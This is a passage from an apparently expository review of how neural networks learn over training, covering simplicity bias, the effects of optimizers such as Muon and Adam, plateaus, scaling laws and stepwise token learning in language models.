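The weak component finishes first, at $t=1$, and the strong one at $t=2$. Under gradient flow the waiting time is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the strong component comes first, with a halfway time of 1.3 in the earlier example, compared with 4.6 for the weak one. Time has different units in the two flows, so only the order and the ratios are comparable.

Spectral flow also removes the plateau between the two components. Gradient flow slows near a saddle point because the gradient there is small, but spectral flow doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Smaller initial weights therefore don't lengthen the wait. The network has two effective units from the start, whereas under gradient flow it has one for most of the run.

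Extra layers bring the finishing times closer together. Vasudeva and colleagues show that with $L$ layers, a component's finishing time is proportional to the $L$-th root of its final strength, so with four layers the strong component in the example would take only 1.4 times as long as the weak one.

They also connect these speeds to how common a class is. In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Under gradient flow, a single-layer model learns the most common class about 1.9 times as fast as the rarest. Under spectral flow, the model learns all three at the same speed and finishes the rarest first. This fits their experiment on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, where a small transformer learned to predict rare tokens sooner with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

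The exact solution assumes that the initial weights already line up with the singular directions of the task. Small weights line up on their own under gradient flow, but not under spectral updates, which don't favour any direction. Training with finite steps also departs from the exact solution, because when the network has nearly learned a component, the gradient is tiny but the optimizer still takes a full-sized step, so the component oscillates around its target.

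### What losing the order costs and gains

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether a nonlinear network behaves similarly. They added a bright pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position revealed the class, and trained a small convolutional network. With SGD, the network relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than with Muon. By the end of training, when the pixel and the shape indicated different classes, the SGD network more often followed the shape, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel.

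Most people would call the pixel the simpler clue, so SGD favoured the more complicated one here. Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the strength of each clue in the data. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD favoured the pixel instead, which gave Muon the advantage. A linear classifier could read both clues from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had found both clues, but the optimizers weighted them differently.

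Muon's equal learning speeds can also prevent a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. In one experiment, seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven outputs all required the same mapping. Every source and output had its own linear layer, with one shared layer between them. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-output combinations. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers on the other 35, while the network trained with spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 perfectly but failed on the rest.

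Under gradient descent, a shared solution receives gradient from many combinations at once, so it grows faster than separate solutions for each combination. Spectral updates remove this advantage because they ignore the gradient's size. The hidden layers were consistent with this explanation. The layer trained with SGD was close to rank 4, which is all the mapping requires, while the layer trained with spectral updates had a much higher effective rank.

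In linear self-attention, gradient flow learns attention heads one at a time, but Dragutinović and colleagues show that spectral flow learns them all together. They also trained a small transformer with softmax attention to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, the model could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but it could not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW (a common variant of Adam).

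SGD's advantage in this last experiment disappeared when the model used cross-entropy loss, layer normalization (which rescales the hidden states), feed-forward layers, or smaller heads. Ordinary language models use the first three, so the experiment is weak evidence that Muon harms them.

### Adam against plain gradient descent

Adam scales each weight's step separately, which makes the singular values hard to follow mathematically. Theorists often study sign descent instead, which is Adam without its running averages. It moves every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. In a diagonal linear network, sign descent and spectral gradient descent are identical.

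In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared sign descent with gradient flow on a two-class task in the plane. One class forms a cluster on the left. The other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low, so the best boundary is bent. They prove that gradient flow turns every neuron in a two-layer ReLU network towards the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. Under sign descent, some neurons end up pointing diagonally and the boundary bends, because a small vertical gradient moves the weights as far as a large horizontal one.

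The proofs assume fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but simulations of full Adam with the usual loss gave similar boundaries. The difference in test accuracy on this task was small, about 0.3 percentage points.

The gap between SGD and Adam was larger when a simple clue was misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on images with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. On the hardest group of test images, where the digit and label disagreed, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks were mostly following the digit. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on this group rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Even the SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs that it wasn't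 using in its predictions.

Adam doesn't always favour the more complex clue. In the pixel experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues found that it could also do worse than SGD. DePavia and colleagues' rotation experiment showed that its preference depends on the coordinates of the data. Adam doesn't remove plateaus in general either, since Gopalani and Hu's transformers stalled when trained with it.

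### Learning the activation function

The architecture can also strengthen or weaken the bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with activation functions learned separately for each dataset. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, which allows smooth curves, waves and sharp jumps. To learn a function, they trained a network from new random weights with the function fixed, then adjusted the function to lower the loss on held-out data. Repeating this with different weights and data splits produced a function that worked in new networks.

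They measured a network's complexity by its total variation: how far the output moves up and down, in total, along a straight line between two training examples. Whether more complexity helped depended on the task:

- Image classification hardly benefited. Starting from a ReLU, the method arrived at something close to the GELU, which is already in wide use.
- Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity, with squared error, benefited clearly. Networks with higher total variation were more accurate.
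- On 16 datasets of tabular data, learned functions closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees. A small change in one column can change the right answer abruptly, which suits trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some of them ReLU networks already did well.
- On addition modulo 27, learned functions almost eliminated grokking, and the network reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner.

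Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias comes from design choices and isn't an unavoidable effect of SGD. Their conclusion is more about how complex the trained function is than about the order of learning. On a dataset of electricity prices, complexity, measured by total variation, rose during training in every network they examined, including those with learned activation functions. But total variation depends on the scale of the output, so the rise doesn't show that the networks learned simpler patterns first.

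### Networks that stop at the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* introduced the combined digit-and-photograph images and artificial data in which simplicity is defined exactly. Each coordinate of the artificial data is a feature. In the simplest feature, a threshold separates the two classes. In others, the classes alternate in five or seven bands. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to use it as well as possible. This number is one for the threshold, four for five bands and six for seven.

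Networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when the data also contained 249 equally predictive complex ones. They could learn the complex features, since they used them successfully when the simple one was absent. When the data had one five-band feature and many seven-band ones, networks relied on the five-band feature. So whether a network learns a feature can depend on which other features are available.

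A lack of remaining error may not fully explain the bias, which persisted when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and each seven-band feature was always right. Fully connected networks then reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. They classified 98% to 99.9% of their training examples correctly, so they must also have fitted most of the examples where the simple feature was wrong, presumably by memorizing them.

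The accompanying theorem covers a simpler case, with one threshold feature and one three-band feature among $d$ inputs. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the threshold feature are about $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the three-band feature, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't rule out a network learning the bands much later.

Training can be designed to counteract this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) treats the top singular directions of the weights as a network's main features and uses a projection during training to encourage others. Networks from later rounds of this procedure contained more information about the photographs. But on more practical image tasks, combining these networks did not clearly work better than combining ordinary ones.

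### Early alignment and the optimization threshold

Training can also stop while much of the training error remains. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks trained on a linear target with noise, $y=\beta\cdot x+\text{noise}$. They prove that, given enough examples, gradient flow from small weights never fits the noise exactly, however wide the network is, even though a network with enough neurons could.

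The cause lies at the start of training. While the output is near zero, a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and output weight $a$ obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=a\,D(w),\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=w\cdot D(w),\qquad D(w)=\frac1n\sum_{k:\,w\cdot x_k>0}y_k\,x_k.$$

The sum includes only the examples that activate the neuron. A neuron with positive $a$ turns towards $D(w)$, and one with negative $a$ turns away from it, until $w$ is parallel to $D(w)$. If the initial weights are small enough, the neuron finishes turning before it is large enough to affect the output.

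Suppose the inputs are symmetric, so that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. Every neuron is active on exactly one of the two, and either one would contribute the same amount to $D(w)$ on average, because $(\beta\cdot x)\,x$ is the same for both. With unlimited data, $D(w)$ is therefore the same for every neuron. If the inputs also have equal variance in all directions, it equals $\tfrac12\beta$. All neurons then line up with $\beta$ or $-\beta$, depending on the sign of $a$.

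After that, the neurons with positive $a$ are all active on the same half of the data. They grow together until their sum is the least-squares linear fit to that half, and the other neurons do the same for the other half. Fitting the noise would require kinks at many places among the data points, but the neurons' kinks now all lie close to one plane. The network has reached a local minimum that a network with two neurons could also reach. In the saddle-point account, neurons still near zero would let the network escape, but here every neuron has already grown along one of the two directions.

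The number of examples matters because $D(w)$ is an average over a finite sample, which differs from its limit by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. With few examples, neurons can stop in many directions, up to order $2^n$ if the inputs are perpendicular to one another, and the network keeps enough variety to fit the noise. The theorem guarantees two such directions once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d^3\log d$. Boursier and Flammarion use the term "optimization threshold" for the point at which networks stop fitting their training data.

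They tested this on a network with five inputs and 10,000 neurons, or 60,000 weights. Below about 3,000 examples, the trained network fitted its data exactly and had a much higher test loss than least squares. Above that, it left the noise unfitted and its test loss came close to the lowest possible. With 500 examples, 69% of neurons had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.9 with the least-squares direction, compared with 9% with 5,000 examples.

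Stopping early helps here because the remaining training error is noise, and nobody has to choose when to stop. The proof also requires that no inputs lie near the plane perpendicular to $\beta$ and that the output weights start larger than the hidden ones. The experiment met neither condition, and the few neurons that failed to align fitted a little of the noise. Further experiments with Adam, GELU activations and a more complex target gave similar results, but it is unclear whether early alignment explains why large models sometimes fail to fit their training data.

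### "Simple first, complex later" as a general law

The phrase combines two claims that fail for different reasons. "Simple first" depends on what determines the speed of learning. Plain gradient descent from small weights favours strong directions, which often belong to simple functions, but the pixel experiment shows that they don't have to. Spectral updates remove that preference in linear networks. These experiments did not test whether Muon also changes the order in which networks learn polynomial degrees or n-grams.

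After learning a simple feature, a network can learn a complex one only if enough error remains to drive learning and some neurons can still respond to that error. When the simple feature predicts every label, too little error remains. In Boursier and Flammarion's networks, the neurons can no longer respond to the remaining error. Even when both conditions hold, a network may memorize the examples that the simple feature gets wrong instead of learning the complex feature.

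Training can also move back towards simplicity. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that the neurons that dominate a network's output first cluster around a few directions, and that the number of directions doesn't depend on the network's width. For data with a pattern like XOR (the parity of two signs), they show that the bias becomes stronger late in training, assuming that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way. They checked this assumption only by experiment. Their tests on images that combine digits and photographs support the prediction that features from the middle of training transfer better to new tasks. Teney and colleagues saw a similar reversal on such images. Activation functions tuned for the photographs first steered networks towards the photographs, but after long enough training the networks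 relied mainly on the digits.

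## Smooth loss curves in large language models

Most theories of plateaus predict a loss curve with steps, but the loss of a large language model mostly falls smoothly. A power law describes much of the curve:

$$L(t)\approx E+C\,t^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that remains however long training lasts, and $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Researchers call such relations scaling laws, and similar ones hold for model size and the amount of data. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when networks of different sizes are trained to make the best use of a given amount of computation, their entire loss curves fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling.

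The missing steps have two main explanations. Natural data might make plateaus too short or too faint to see, or each skill might have its own plateau and drop, with so many drops at different times that the total loss looks smooth. Only the second explanation predicts that steps will reappear when researchers track one skill at a time.

### Data that shorten plateaus

In *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, Yoshida and Okada (2020) asked why the plateaus that theorists had studied since the 1990s seldom appear in practice. They analysed a network with two hidden neurons that learns from the outputs of another network of the same size. The plateau lasts while the two neurons are nearly alike, as in Saad and Solla's work. For inputs with many dimensions, the data affect the learning curve only through the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which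 are the variances of the inputs along their main directions.

Yoshida and Okada solved the resulting equations numerically. When all eigenvalues were equal, shrinking them made the plateau longer but lower, and so harder to notice. They also set half the eigenvalues above 1 and half below, keeping the average at 1. Moving the two values further apart shortened the plateau. Natural images have widely spread variances, so this effect could explain why plateaus are rare in practice.

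In linear networks, a wider spread of singular values makes plateaus longer because it separates the learning of one component from the next. Yoshida and Okada's plateau instead ends when two neurons specialize, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the linear case.

Their small network had a clear plateau when trained on measurements of iris flowers, but not on MNIST digits. They caution that the MNIST runs may contain a plateau too long and low to recognize. A calculation for two hidden neurons is also weak evidence about language models. Gopalani and Hu found that transformers can still plateau when trained on fresh data at every step.

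### Many small steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed the second explanation. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills, each of which a network has either learned or not. Number the skills from the most to the least common, and suppose that skill $k$ matters for a share

$$p_k\propto k^{-(1+a)}$$

of the examples, where $a>0$. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the loss left after the first $n$ skills is

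$$L_n-E\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+a)}\;\approx\;\int_n^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk\;=\;\frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

Now suppose that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, as in the single-neuron network when its pattern appears in only some examples. Skill $n$ then takes a time proportional to $n^{1+a}$, so by time $t$ the network has learned about $t^{1/(1+a)}$ skills. Substituting this for $n$ gives

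$$L(t)-E\;\propto\;t^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

The table shows the individual steps for $a=0.4$, if the network learns the first skill at time 1.

| Skill | Time of the step | Share of the remaining loss it removes | Loss left afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 25 | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 631 | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 15,800 | 0.04% | 0.05 |

The first few drops should be visible in the total loss, but the later ones are too small to see, even if each is sudden.

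Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks with $a=0.4$. Each task was to compute the parity of its own three bits out of 100, and a marker in the input identified the task. The loss on each task plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of task frequency, and the total loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built separate skills with power-law frequencies into the data.

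### Proofs, and other routes to a power law

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a version of this result without assuming in advance that the network learns each skill independently. Their target is a sum of functions of separate hidden directions:

$$f_*(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x),\qquad a_p\propto p^{-\beta},\quad \beta>\tfrac12.$$

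The directions $v_p$ are perpendicular to one another, the inputs are Gaussian, and $\sigma$ is an even function with information exponent above 2. The network learns direction $p$ at a time proportional to $p^\beta$, apart from logarithmic factors. Almost nothing happens along that direction until shortly before this time, and learning is nearly complete shortly after it. Each step removes a part of the loss proportional to $a_p^2$, so the total falls as

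$$L(t)\propto t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$$

until it reaches a floor set by the network's width. For $\beta=0.8$, the exponent is 0.75.

The directions hardly interfere with one another because the initial weights are tiny. Once a neuron has learned its direction, that part of the error disappears, and the other neurons train on the error that remains. The proof assumes that the number of directions is at most a small power of the input dimension and that each neuron's output weight is tied to the length of its hidden weights.

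The exponent differs from that of Michaud and colleagues because it depends on how a step's size relates to its timing. If step $k$ has size $k^{-b}$ and comes at time $k^c$, the same calculation gives an exponent of $(b-1)/c$. Many combinations of $b$ and $c$ produce the same curve, so one can't infer the frequencies of the skills from the exponent alone.

A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that superposition makes their model train up to ten times faster, with an exponent of about 1 whatever the data. Without superposition, the model learns features one after another, and the exponent depends on the data.

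A power law can also arise without steps. If the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a kernel method and the squared target coefficients $\beta_k^2$ are both proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, the total loss again falls as $t^{-a/(1+a)}$, although learning doesn't speed up in any component. Ren and colleagues note that one of their exponents matches earlier results for linear models, which have a different mechanism. A smooth total loss is therefore not evidence of hidden steps, though it is compatible with them.

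### The loss on single tokens

Losses on individual tokens provide more direct evidence. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most, it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several skills, but acknowledge that learning might simply be gradual. They had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

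They also tried to measure how common the skills are. They grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, on the assumption that tokens with similar gradients use the same part of the network. On a log-log plot, group size fell with rank with a slope of about $-1.24$. The theory predicted a slope of $-(1+a)$, or about $-1.08$, where $a = 0.083$ is the exponent with which the loss fell with model size. This is a weak test because the measured slope has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, more than twice the value of $a$.

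*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with more than 110 training runs on models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, with a high plateau, a drop and a lower plateau, and took the middle of the drop as the token's learning time. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the learning times roughly followed a power law. The drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late. Combining one average shape with the learning times closely reproduced the slope of the total loss.

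Part of this agreement comes from the method. An S-shaped fit gives every token one main drop, and if the fits are good, their sum must be close to the total. The notable result is that a single shared shape is enough. That shape only has to be narrow compared with the spread of learning times, and need not be sudden.

Grouping or aligning curves by when they fall can also create steps. Suppose the loss on each of many tokens changes at random and independently between checkpoints, 50 times in all. If we select the tokens whose largest fall came at the 25th change, their average curve drops there by about 2.25 times the typical size of a change, even though the network learned nothing. The average for the same tokens would show no such drop in a new run.

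Wang and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing three runs with different random seeds. In the examples they show, each token's loss fell at similar times and in similar ways across the runs. They also gave more weight to training samples whose tokens had learning times in a chosen interval, which made the validation loss fall 11% faster. This suggests that the learning times are a real property of the data, but the reweighting could have the same benefit if each token were learned gradually around a typical time.

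Even a repeatable drop on one token doesn't rule out a fixed kernel. On a convex problem, the loss that training minimizes can't fall at an increasing rate, but its individual parts can. With squared error, for example, the error on a single example could be $2e^{-t}-e^{-2t}$, which starts flat because the slopes of the two terms cancel at $t=0$, and then falls faster.

### Syntax in a masked language model

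Changing when a network learns a skill is a stronger test than only observing the learning. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. Some attention heads in trained BERT models focus on grammatically related words, for example linking a verb to its object. To measure this syntactic attention, the researchers chose the best head for each type of relation and counted how often it picked out the correct word.

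The total loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling acceptable sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves", from unacceptable ones, such as "These patients do respect himself". The changes were still abrupt when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they plotted progress against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps.

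To change the timing, they added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum\gamma.$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ is the highest attention any head gives to the pair. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative $\lambda$ encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
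|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither sudden change occurred and grammatical accuracy was lower. Brief suppression made attention rise earlier and more strongly afterward, whereas longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise. Grammar consistently improved after attention rose, even when suppression changed the timing of that rise. This is good evidence that the grammatical skill depends on syntactic attention or on something closely tied to it. However, the extra term used to suppress attention could also affect other parts of the network, and the small advantage of brief suppression had vanished by 300,000 steps.

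Among 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, those with stronger syntactic attention were not better at grammar. Comparing only finished models would therefore not have revealed the connection between the two. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the attention only has to pass a threshold.

The study also complicates the idea that networks become steadily more complex. One measure of complexity is the number of dimensions over which the model's internal vectors spread. This number fell during most of training and rose only between the jump in attention and the jump in grammar.

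The model with suppressed attention is a better example of a hidden step than BERT, whose main drop was visible in the total loss. After an early drop at about 6,000 steps, the model's loss declined smoothly, but its ability to fill in a word from a short fragment of text improved in a series of jumps, first for longer fragments and then for shorter ones. Ordinary language models match n-gram frequencies in the opposite order, from short to long. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sudden changes like these might disappear with better training settings.

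### POLCA: splitting the loss by direction

If a token depends on several skills, even its own loss curve may look smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss a second time, by direction in the space of weights. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), works as follows:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the total loss curves most strongly, leaving out directions already chosen.
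2. For each token $x$ and direction $b$, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along $b$:

$$\Delta L_b(x)\approx\bigl(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\bigr)+\text{a curvature correction}.$$

3. Add up these changes over time to get one curve for each token and direction.
4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

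The first factor in the formula is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. Kangaslahti and colleagues drop directions along which the average loss rises, and for each remaining direction they drop the tokens whose loss rises along it. They say a group has a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerate most, on average, after the total loss has flattened.

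The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the additions that require carrying a 1. Only 51% of tokens in the best of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

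The second model had 40 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that passed the filter, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, contained cases of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for some groups changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

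Kangaslahti and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the chosen directions:

| Directions | Share of carries in the best group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest curvature | 97% | 35.5% |
| Strongest curvature, checkpoints in random order | 86% | 30.4% |
| Random | 90% | 3.1% |

Random directions also revealed the carries, so finding a meaningful group doesn't require special directions. But late breakthroughs almost disappeared with random directions. This is some evidence against the idea that the grouping method alone creates them, since it would have done so with random directions too. It also means the number of breakthroughs depends heavily on which directions the researchers choose. Directions taken from late checkpoints may be especially likely to show late changes.

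The definition of a breakthrough is also loose. Every curve has a time of greatest acceleration, so a group can qualify without a large or sharp change. The researchers chose their grouping settings to work well on the addition task, where they already knew the skills, so the 97% figure is somewhat optimistic. For English, they refined the automatic labels by hand. A breakthrough along one direction doesn't mean that the model's predictions suddenly improved, because the ordinary loss on these tokens could remain smooth.

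### What a stronger test would need

To guard against steps created by selection, researchers could form the groups in one training run and measure their timing in another. For POLCA, this would require matching directions between runs, since two networks can store the same skill in different weights. Single tokens are easier to match, as Wang and colleagues' comparison of seeds shows. Researchers could also test whether their S-shaped curves fit held-out checkpoints better than gradual curves with the same number of parameters.

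Neither test would show that a group of tokens depends on one skill. To show that, researchers would have to delay the model's learning of the skill and check that the loss falls later on those tokens but not on others. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but they already knew which skill to look for and how to measure it inside the network.

The models studied are also far smaller than current systems, which Simon and colleagues describe as having hundreds of billions of parameters and training on trillions of tokens. The largest models in Wang and colleagues' study had 6 billion parameters, and POLCA's English model had 40 million. POLCA requires frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations. Using random directions instead takes less compute but misses most late breakthroughs. We therefore do not know whether the largest models learn individual skills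 suddenly, or whether most of their progress is gradual at every level of detail.
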